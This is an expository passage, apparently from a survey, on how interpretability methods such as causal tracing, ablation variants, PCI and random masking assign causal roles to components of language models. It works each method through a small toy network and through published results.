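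Meng and colleagues then looked at the two components that update the hidden state in each layer: the attention heads and the MLP, which processes each position separately. Restoring one layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. These results are averages, and some prompts differ. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the important position was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last subject token.

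The indirect effect is a probability-raising test. It has the form Suppes used, except that an intervention replaces conditioning:

P(o | do(h = clean value)) > P(o), under noise.

The distribution of ε comes entirely from the experimenter, because GPT-2 XL adds no noise to its own input. For any single draw of noise, the effect is the difference between two exact numbers. Those numbers are probabilities that the model assigns to a next token, which are a separate source of probability. The effect is also averaged over 1,000 prompts, so the finding about layer 15 depends on the choice of prompts as well as the noise.

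### Flipping bits in the example network

On the input (1,1), the counterfactual test found no cause of Y = 1, because either a or b is enough on its own. We can apply causal tracing by flipping each input bit independently with probability q, which gives four possible draws of noise.

| Bits flipped | Probability | Corrupted Y | Y with a restored | Y with c or d restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − q)² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
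| x1 only | q(1 − q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | q(1 − q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | q² | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The corrupted output is 1 with probability 1 − q². Restoring either a or b makes it 1 for certain, an increase of q², while restoring c or d changes nothing. So causal tracing separates the two drivers from the idle copy and the inhibitor on the input where the counterfactual test could not. It succeeds because the noise sometimes turns off both drivers, and then the output depends on whichever one the experimenter restores.

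The size of the effect, however, depends on the noise level. It is 0.01 at q = 0.1 and 0.25 at q = 0.5. A researcher who counts anything above 0.05 as a cause will count a as a cause only when q is above about 0.22, even though the network is the same throughout. Sampling makes weak noise even less informative, because ten draws at q = 0.1 would usually include none that flips both bits, and the measured effect would then be exactly zero.

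Part of the problem is that causal tracing compares restoring a with leaving it as it is after the noise, and weak noise usually leaves a undamaged. The effect, q², is the probability that the noise damages a multiplied by the probability that it damages b. If the experimenter instead compared setting a to 1 with setting it to 0, under the same noise, the effect would be q. In both comparisons a raises the probability of Y = 1, but at q = 0.1 only the second effect passes the threshold for reporting.

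Stronger noise can hide a component's role. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) contrasts an OR circuit, which needs only one of two components, with an AND circuit, which needs both. If the corruption damages both components, restoring one reveals its role in the OR circuit but not in the AND circuit, where the other component is still wrong. Random flips sometimes damage only one component, so restoring it can reveal its role in the AND circuit too. For an AND circuit on the input (1,1), if each component is flipped independently with probability q, each has an effect of q(1 − q). This rises to 0.25 at q = 0.5 and falls back to zero at q = 1, where both components are always flipped.

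### How much noise?

Meng and colleagues usually added noise at three standard deviations. When they used one standard deviation, the noise did so little damage that they could hardly measure the effect of restoring activations. Heimersheim and Nanda call the method highly sensitive to the noise level, and say a model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

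More recently, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* by tracing facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Lu and colleagues measured how far the logit of the right answer exceeded that of a chosen wrong one. Over 128 prompts, they then varied the noise while restoring the contribution of the same expert in layer 44. The last column shows the amount recovered divided by the damage.

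| Noise, in standard deviations | Damage to the logit difference | Recovered by the expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

As the noise increases, the expert's effect grows almost fivefold, mostly between one and two standard deviations, but its share of the damage barely changes. This suggests reporting the share. In the example network, the share on (1,1) is 100% at any noise level above zero, because restoring a undoes all the damage.

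Restoring a unit can also lower the probability of the clean output. On the input (1,0), noise makes the output 0 only when it flips x1 and leaves x2 alone, so it lowers the probability of Y = 1 by q(1 − q). Restoring b to its clean value of 0 lowers that probability by a further q², because it cancels the flips of x2 that would have kept the output at 1 when x1 also flipped. This further drop is 11% of the drop caused by the noise at q = 0.1 and 100% of it at q = 0.5. Here the share depends on the noise too, and b appears to hinder the output seriously only when the noise is strong.

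Shares also become unstable when the damage is close to zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation affects a language model's numerical estimate, therefore caps the most extreme 5% of scores at each end. Lu and colleagues chose the layer and the expert using noise of three standard deviations, and drew the noise only once per prompt. Their table shows that one expert's share is stable, but it doesn't show that a new search at a lower noise level would have picked the same expert.

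### Noise compared with a different prompt

The experimenter can replace the Eiffel Tower with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum, instead of adding noise, and then test whether inserting a hidden state from the original run brings back "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this token replacement with Gaussian noise at three standard deviations.

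They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 small, they tested naming the right person after a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and naming a later year. Méloux and colleagues later used both of these tasks. They tested arithmetic in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. In the table, "8.10" means attention head 10 in layer 8, and the lists give the heads that raised the probability of a right answer.

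| Task | Gaussian noise | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Clear MLP peak near layer 16 | No clear peak; the noise peak is 2 to 5 times higher |
| Naming the right person | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
| Naming a later year | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Addition and subtraction | Flatter | Up to 4 times more concentrated |

The factual-recall result matters most because the peak in the middle layers was the main evidence for Meng and colleagues' account of where facts are stored. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLPs together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. Part of the original peak may therefore come from the layers acting together rather than from any single layer. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak is an illusion, and the arithmetic results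 show that noise doesn't exaggerate peaks in general.

For the later-year task, the two methods agree on only two heads. All three heads from token replacement also appear in earlier studies that used more elaborate methods, whereas Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as hard to interpret. They listed a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Because this cutoff adjusts to the overall size of the effects, the lists must differ because the methods rank the heads differently, not merely because one method does more damage. The lists also depend on how one measures the output. With logits, the two lists for naming the right person differ by a single head. Zhang and Nanda tested only one noise level, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement milder noise would remove.

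An experimenter who replaces tokens still has to choose a distribution. In the example network, replacing (1,1) with (0,0) gives an effect of 1. Replacing it with (0,1) gives no effect, because the output stays correct. If the experimenter uses both replacements, the average effect depends on how often each occurs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, accepts that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, and reports separate experiments that swap either the symbol of the right answer or its content.

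The result also depends on which words are corrupted. In the sentence about John and Mary, three "name mover" heads copy the answer to the end. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with nearly every combination of corruption method and output measure.

### Does noise break the model?

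Zhang and Nanda's main objection to noise is that it puts the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use. This is plausible, because adding independent noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings makes their standard deviation √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, times as large. No text produces such inputs, so a hidden state could score highly because it repairs damage specific to the noise, even if it has little to do with how the model normally answers.

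Their evidence comes from the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement preserved this pattern but switched the names. Noise on the second "John" left the attention split, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The split is weak evidence on its own, because it is what we would expect if the model couldn't tell which name was repeated. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the earlier heads that normally steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise, so some other damage was still reaching the name movers. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists.

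Meng and colleagues had already tried other kinds of noise. When they used noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, the effects were smaller but still large enough to trace. They describe their results as robust across these kinds of noise.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, offer a better reply, because they checked causal tracing against methods that use no noise. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. In two of them, LLaDA and Dream, causal tracing with noise of three standard deviations identified the same location that Meng and colleagues had found, early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Park and Jo also scored the layers by how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each MLP's output, and by how much the answer degraded when they set MLP outputs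 to zero. These scores had rank correlations with causal tracing of between 0.90 and 0.98. Setting outputs to zero may itself create strange states, but measuring sensitivity on an unmodified run does not, so the location probably isn't an artifact of the noise. However, rank correlations don't measure the sizes of the effects, which determine whether they pass a fixed threshold.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) addresses this by measuring the size of the disturbance. In Gemma 3, noise and two other interventions shifted hidden states about equally far at two adjacent token positions, but their effects on the model's expressed confidence differed greatly between the two. General disruption would presumably have affected both positions alike, so this is reasonable evidence that the first position matters. However, two shifts of equal size need not disrupt later layers equally.

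The objection also applies to patching without noise. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that unnatural states are common in many kinds of patching and are sometimes harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched states. In the example network, the whole effect of a on (1,1) is such an interaction, because restoring a helps only when the noise has also damaged b. Removing interactions from the estimate would remove the reason for using noise on that input.

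### Causal tracing in 2025 and 2026

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that Gaussian noise "has not been used much recently", but researchers have since returned to it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* closely follows the original procedure, with noise at three standard deviations and ten draws, and applies it across all 64 layers of a model. Lu and colleagues found that restoring their chosen expert in Qwen3 recovered about half as much as restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than the other active experts, so restoring a layer successfully does not imply that any one expert is responsible.

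The method fails in some settings. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports a usable trace for only the largest of six Pythia models, because the smaller ones gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found no causal states with standard tracing in a model that handles both images and text, but found them in early layers with a modified version.

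*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses the name "causal tracing" for a different experiment, which replaces a token and copies corrupted states into the clean run, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues did. On the input (1,1), *a* has no effect under the reverse procedure, whatever the corruption, because *b* keeps its clean value. Two papers could therefore both report a causal trace of this network and reach opposite conclusions about whether *a* is a cause. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the term.

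In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend the method to sets of components and search for the components that together matter most to a chosen measure of performance. If we treat a and b as a set, even the reverse procedure would find them on (1,1), as long as the corruption sometimes sets both to 0.

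## Probabilities from the replacement value: zero, mean and resampled ablation

Causal tracing damages the input and then restores a hidden value, whereas ablation leaves the input alone and removes a unit to test what would have happened without that cause. A forward pass cannot simply skip the unit, because the next layer multiplies the unit's value by a weight. The experimenter therefore has to choose a replacement value, and the result can depend on that choice.

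Experimenters choose the replacement value separately from the inputs. If they study a single prompt, they have no distribution over inputs, but they can still draw the replacement at random. The output may then have a probability between 0 and 1, which comes entirely from the distribution of replacements.

### What to put in the gap

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the commonly used replacement values and adds a new one. In the notation used here, A(x) is a unit's value on input x, f(x) is the network's output, and f(x, v) is its output on x after replacing the unit's value with v. X and X′ are inputs drawn independently from the same dataset.

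| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over the dataset |
| Resampled | A(X′), the value on another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), the value on an altered version π(x) of the same input |
| Optimal | v*, the constant v that minimises E[L(f(X, v), f(X))] |

The loss L measures how far the altered network's output is from the intact network's. Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, find v* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

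Zero, mean and optimal ablation each use one fixed number, so on a single input they either change the example network's output or don't. Resampled ablation gives a probability of changing it, and so does counterfactual ablation if the experimenter picks the altered prompt at random.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the current input. Adding Gaussian noise to a value is only a partial ablation. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the altered prompt usually shares most of its words with the original.

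### One unit, three verdicts

On the input (1,0), where b is 0 and Y is 1, zero ablation of a is the same as the counterfactual test. It flips the output, so the effect is 1. With fair inputs the mean of a is 0.5, and setting a to 0.5 gives a logit of 0.5, so Y stays at 1 and the effect is 0. Resampling a from fair inputs gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the output flips with probability 0.5.

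Mean and resampled ablation give different results for Y here, although they use the same dataset. Resampling produces logits of −0.5 and 1.5 equally often, so the average logit is 0.5, the same as under mean ablation. But Y depends on whether the logit is positive, and averaging a before applying that cutoff is different from averaging the outputs after it. Mean ablation also sets a to 0.5, a value that a never otherwise takes.

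Zero ablation has a different weakness. It cannot show that a unit caused anything by being off, because it replaces a zero with a zero. On the input (0,0), the output is 0 because a and b are both off. Zero ablation changes nothing here, but mean ablation raises the logit to 0.5 and changes the output. The table gives the probability that ablating a changes the output on each of these inputs, followed by two averages over all four fair inputs.

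| Replacement for a | Effect on (1,0) | Effect on (0,0) | P(Y = 1) | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3/4 | 0 |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Resampled | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose we test whether *a* raises the probability of Y = 1 by comparing the intact network with the ablated one. Under zero ablation *a* raises the probability, under mean ablation it lowers it, and under resampled ablation it makes no difference. If we count changed outputs instead, all three methods agree.

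Optimal ablation does not settle which constant to use, at least if the loss is the share of changed outputs. Any constant from 0 to 0.25 changes the output only on (1,0), and any larger constant changes it only on (0,0). These constants are all equally good, but *a* counts as mattering on (1,0) only if the constant is 0.25 or less.

The 0.5 from resampling also depends on how often x1 is 1 in the dataset. Half of the draws replace a 1 with another 1, which leaves x1 unchanged. If x1 were 1 on 90% of the dataset, the same experiment on the same input would give an effect of 0.1, because only one draw in ten would turn a off. A small effect can therefore mean that the unit matters little or that the replacement usually equals the original.

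### Removing information without adding any

Li and Janson argue that ablation causes both *deletion* and *spoofing*, and they want to measure only deletion. Deletion removes the information about the input that the unit's value carried to later layers. Spoofing adds false information, either by making the network treat the input as a different one or by putting the network into a state that never occurred in training.

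The second kind of spoofing can occur in the example network. On (1,1), setting a and b to 0 leaves d at 1, although d is normally 1 only when a and b are both 1. The logit falls to −1.5, lower than any value the intact network produces.

To fix this, they estimate the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. They reason that if two replacements both carry no information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from deleting the component. So they use the constant that does the least damage.

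No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. If a replacement is drawn independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might take, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Suppose that x2 is always 0 in the example network and x1 is 1 on 40% of inputs. Zero ablation of a then changes 40% of the outputs, mean ablation changes 60% and resampled ablation changes 48%. The optimal constant also changes 40%, because 0 is an optimal constant here.

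Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the right person, which Zhang and Nanda also used, as did Méloux and colleagues. They ablated each attention head and MLP block in turn and measured the loss relative to the full model's predictions. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names. The middle column below gives the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match.

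| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

"Counterfactual mean" replaces the value with its average over the altered prompts. For a typical component, zero ablation gives an importance about nine times as large as optimal ablation does, and mean ablation about three times as large. Using a fixed cutoff to decide which components count will therefore produce very different lists depending on the method. Rescaling would not remove the disagreement, because the correlation of 0.590 means that zero ablation also ranks the components substantially differently.

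The proof guarantees that optimal ablation gives a lower loss than the other total methods (apart from any error in the search for v*), so the lower loss is not evidence that it is the right method. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, which is only partial. Optimal ablation removes at least as much information, so Li and Janson take a lower loss as a sign that it adds less false information. The difference is small for the median component here, but they report a much larger one for whole circuits. The rank correlations also favour optimal ablation, but only for someone who already trusts counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation is probably the best of the earlier methods where a suitable altered prompt exists, because a prompt that shares most of its words with the original is less likely to create conflicting information.

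A more basic problem is that the best performance without a component is not the same as what would have happened without it. Suppose x1 is 1 on every input in the dataset, so that a is always 1. The optimal constant can then also be 1, in which case replacing a changes nothing and a is given no importance. Mean and resampled ablation give the same result. Yet on (1,0) the output is 1 only because a is 1. These methods measure whether the network needs a to *vary* with the input. That is reasonable to measure when studying a task, but a value can produce an output without varying. Zero ablation is the crudest of the methods, but it is the only total ablation in the table that is sure to detect this case.

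More recent software tries to detect unusual states after a patch has produced them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes tools for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The tools include zero ablation and swaps between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. They can also measure how far a patched state is from the states that ordinary data produces. If that distance is large, the patch counts as harmless when it has little effect and "pernicious" when it has a large one.

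That warning is sensible, but a large effect can still be real. For example, removing a and b together on (1,1) creates a state that never occurs and changes the output, yet it is correct to conclude that the two units jointly drive the output.

### A replacement taken from another prompt

Counterfactual ablation avoids many strange states by using a value from a similar prompt, but it can find only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

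Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between the two can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. To answer "Germany", the model may well also need components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country. Swapping will miss these components because they have the same values on both prompts.

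An experimenter can use this selectivity to look for components with a particular role. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacement activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveal components that track the language, while those from "The Louvre is in" reveal components that track the landmark. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" reveals components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. Zero ablation would detect a component that mattered for any of these reasons, without showing which.

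When the original input to the example network is (1,0), replacing a's value with its value from (0,0) lowers the logit by 2. With replacement values from (1,1), replacing b raises the logit by 2 and replacing d lowers it by 1, but replacing a has no effect, because a is 1 on both (1,0) and (1,1). A causal claim based on such an experiment is therefore incomplete unless it states the contrast, such as that a's being 1 rather than 0 made the difference.

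Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide set of altered prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to use. The experimenter then replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains.

### Averaging over what to change and what to hold fixed

Even a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading result, because the rest of the network responds to it. In some models, removing one attention head causes a backup head to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup restores about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that adds X to the correct answer's logit appears to add only 0.3X.

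Redundancy may also explain a negative result from Nadaf. In two reward models, each tested on about 695 pairs of answers, the amount a component added to the score did not predict the effect of patching it (mean rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027). Nadaf thinks it plausible that other pathways compensate.

Holding the backup head at its original value would reveal the full effect, but the experimenter must then choose what to hold fixed as well as what to substitute. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose assigning probabilities to both choices. They call the resulting score Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI).

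Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have refused her without checking it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the ordinary counterfactual test. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, whereas changing her credit still makes no difference.

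Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation, roughly, counts a set of factors as a cause if changing them would change the outcome while *some* set of other variables stays at its actual values, provided that no smaller set of factors would do. PCI replaces "some set" with an average. To score a factor:

1. Draw any background noise in the model.
2. Draw a set of suspects to change, which includes the factor, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values. The distribution over these pairs is called Γ.
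3. Draw new values for the suspects from a distribution Δ, which excludes their actual combination of values.
4. Run the model once with the suspects at their actual values and once with the new values, using the same noise and holding the same variables fixed.
5. For a yes-or-no outcome, score 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

The PCI score is the average over many draws, multiplied by the probability that Γ includes the factor among the suspects. In a version of the bank with probabilistic rules (for instance, it checks 20% of women), Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the analyst never holds the failed check fixed, the order reverses, and gender scores 0.210 and credit 0.240.

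Urbaniak and colleagues also have a philosophical reason for averaging. Suppose someone drops a lit match far from a petrol station. The match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a blaze. Under some way of holding other factors fixed, the match counts as a cause, just as it would if the person had dropped it beside the pump. Averaging can give less weight to the unlikely route through the squirrel.

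On the input (1,1), changing one unit at a time found no cause, but PCI identifies a as a cause. Let the suspects be a and b. Γ chooses {a}, {b} or {a, b} with equal probability and holds nothing else fixed, and Δ switches each chosen unit to its other value. Only changing both units flips the output, so a and b each score 1/3.

On (1,0), b scores 0 and a scores 1/3, the same as on (1,1), even though a alone determines the output there. This happens because changing a and b together on (1,0) turns b on, which keeps the output at 1. If Γ were restricted to single units, a would score 1/2 on (1,0) and 0 on (1,1).

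Larger sets have a drawback too. Suppose there is a third suspect, e, which copies an input of its own and has an outgoing weight of zero. When all three units are 1 and Γ gives the seven possible sets equal probability, a scores 2/7 and e scores 1/7. Although e has no effect on the output, it gets a positive score because it is sometimes in the same set as the two units that matter.

### The agreement with Halpern, and the analyst's choices

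Urbaniak and colleagues prove that PCI and Halpern's definition can identify the same *sets* as causes. When the noise is fixed, the model is deterministic, and a set's score can be summed over every choice of variables to hold fixed. This total is positive for every actual cause. A positive total means that the outcome occurred and that changing the set could have prevented it, with some variables held fixed. The actual causes among the suspects are exactly the sets that have a positive total and contain no smaller set with a positive total. This condition rules out {a, b, e}, which includes the idle unit, because it contains {a, b}.

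The agreement covers only whether a score is zero, so it does not justify the sizes of the scores. An analyst also cannot skip the last step by picking the highest-scoring set. In a counterexample from Urbaniak and colleagues, the outcome occurs if either of two factors is present. When both are present, the pair is the actual cause, but a single factor can score higher than the pair when scores are averaged over the noise.

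The proofs also require Γ to give every permissible choice positive probability and Δ to cover every alternative combination of values. No suspect may be a deterministic function of the others, which is a serious restriction for a neural network. In the example network, c always equals a, and d always equals a times b, so the four units cannot all be suspects. In a larger network, a full layer determines every unit computed from it. A test can still hold those later units fixed, but the proofs do not cover a test that treats them and the whole earlier layer as suspects.

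Urbaniak and colleagues say that no general principle determines how large the sets of suspects should be, so the analyst must choose a limit. They recommend checking whether the ranking changes as the limit rises. A factor can score higher only because Γ includes it more often, so they advise correcting for this before comparing factors. For continuous variables, the analyst must also decide how far an alternative value has to be from the actual one. If a variable has a standard normal distribution and its actual value is the mean, excluding values within 0.2 of the mean removes about 16% of the distribution, and excluding values within 0.8 removes about 58%.

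Sampling is faster than checking every set, except in the worst case, but it can miss a rare combination that reveals a cause. In one benchmark, an exhaustive search timed out at 17 variables, while PCI still identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, in addition to its individual units.

Urbaniak and colleagues' advice about Δ would settle some of the disputes over ablation if it could be applied to a network. They say an alternative value should be plausible according to the model, reflect the rest of the actual situation, and not depend on the outcome under investigation. Optimal ablation fails the last requirement because it uses the outputs to choose its constant. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend drawing the alternative from the model's own distribution, given the actual values of everything upstream, and excluding the actual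 value.

In a forward pass, however, the upstream values determine each hidden unit's value, so excluding the actual value leaves nothing to draw from. When a variable has only one possible value, one fallback Urbaniak and colleagues suggest is to use its overall distribution. For a hidden unit, that means resampled ablation without the draws that leave the unit unchanged. On (1,0), the effect of a is then 1, and the analyst has to choose the dataset that the alternatives come from.

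## Probabilities from random masks: dropout and stochastic parameter decomposition

Urbaniak and colleagues change randomly chosen sets of variables because changing one at a time can miss a cause. Random masks apply the same idea to a whole network. A mask is a number that multiplies a unit's activation or a weight, so a mask of 0 switches the unit or weight off and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. If an experimenter keeps the input and weights fixed but draws new masks for every run, the output can vary, so each possible output has a probability.

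### Dropout

Random masks began as a training technique called dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012. Dropout switches off a new random selection of units at each training step. *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* (Manita, Peletier and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of running such a network. The random mode multiplies each connection by a random filter value of 0 or 1. The deterministic mode multiplies it by the filter's average value, so a connection that was present 80% of the time in training passes on 80% of its signal. Engineers usually train in the random mode and predict in the deterministic one.

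*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interpreted dropout as a form of uncertainty about the weights, which gave researchers a reason to keep applying random masks during prediction. In this practice, called Monte Carlo dropout, they run the network many times on one input and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The same runs can also be used to test whether a unit is a cause of the output, by comparing how often the output occurs when the unit is on and when it is off. Only the random draw determines a unit's mask, so conditioning on the mask gives the same answer as intervening on it, as in a randomised trial. Every run includes a mask for every unit, so one set of runs provides an estimate for each unit.

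### Causes that single removals miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who remove one component at a time will systematically miss some causes. One reason is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough for the effect, as units a and b are on the input (1,1). Mueller imagines a language model in which one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, either neuron might be enough for the prediction, so removing just one would have little effect.

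Preemption causes a similar problem. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed. Mueller says that removing components one at a time will find the active cause and miss its backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup takes over completely, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the test misses both.

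McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. Using prompts that require factual knowledge, they measured how much each layer's output contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell under resampled ablation of the layer, with values from 15 other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

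To find out why, they looked at how later layers responded when a layer was removed. In one example they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs had contributed negatively to the answer, and their negative contributions shrank, which further reduced the apparent importance of the missing layer. McGrath and colleagues call these first examples "largely anecdotal" and follow them with an analysis of the whole dataset.

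Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cutoff, which can exclude causes with small effects. Mueller also rejects the reply that missing a few causes is acceptable, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then tend to miss those kinds.

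Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but *n* components have 2ⁿ combinations. Mueller suggests a greedy search (adding components to the set one at a time) as a compromise. Random masks are another compromise, since each run tests one combination.

### Masks on the example network

Take the input (1,1), where removing any single unit leaves Y at 1. Keep each unit with probability p, independently of the others, and do not rescale the units that remain. The output is now 1 unless a and b are both off, so

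P(Y = 1 | a on) = 1

P(Y = 1 | a off) = p.

The presence of *a* raises the probability of Y = 1 by 1 − p. The table compares this with removing only one unit, and with masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the last column, the effect is the difference in P(Y = 1) between a mask of 1 and a mask of 0.

| Unit | Removed alone | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Masks from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
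| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

All three kinds of mask distinguish the drivers from the idle copy, but they give different results for d. Fractional masks can weaken a and b until the logit is so close to zero that the 1 d subtracts changes the output. With on/off masks, that subtraction never changes the output.

Masks also partly repair the conditioning tests. With p = 0.5 and the input fixed, P(Y = 1) is 0.75 and rises to 1 given that a is on, so the input no longer screens a off. But b does, because when b is on, Y is 1 whether or not a is on. Reichenbach's definition allows simultaneous events to screen off a cause, so a still fails it. Suppes's partition test is more lenient, because b would have to screen a off both when b is on and when b is off. It doesn't when b is off, since the output then depends entirely on a.

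All sixteen combinations of the four units can now occur on this one input, so background contexts work as Cartwright intended. Unit a raises the probability of Y = 1 in the contexts where b is off and makes no difference where b is on. It therefore fails Cartwright's requirement that a cause raise the probability in every context. Units a and b meet Skyrms's weaker condition, but c and d do not.

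The size of the effect depends on how often the experimenter drops units. When p is close to 1, the test is almost the same as removing a alone, and the effect approaches 0. When p is close to 0, a is usually the only unit left, and the effect approaches 1. If each of *k* units is enough to produce the output, each has an effect of (1 − p)^(k − 1). For ten such units and p = 0.5 this is about 0.002, so masking can miss heavily redundant causes too. Dropping more units would reveal them but hide causes that only work together, because each unit has an effect of p^(k − 1) when the output needs all *k*.

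Under random masks, backup units also get a nonzero effect. Suppose a main unit and a backup are each enough to produce the output, and the backup turns on only when the main unit is off. In the ordinary run the main unit is on, so the backup is off and contributes nothing. Yet both units have an effect of 1 − p. In Hitchcock's example, Billy's missed throw likewise raised the probability of the outcome without contributing to it.

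Masking, like zero ablation, changes nothing when the input is (0,0), so it cannot show that a and b being off causes Y to be 0. For such cases, Mueller recommends switching inactive components on as well as active ones off.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

A network's units don't necessarily correspond to the separate steps of its computation, so masking units may test the wrong things. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead mask parts of the weights, which they find through training. Their method, SPD, builds on *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which also divided a network's weights into components. In that earlier method, activating a component amounted to leaving it unmasked while masking the others.

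SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors. V_c determines which pattern in the layer's input the subcomponent responds to, and U_c determines what the subcomponent adds to the layer's output.

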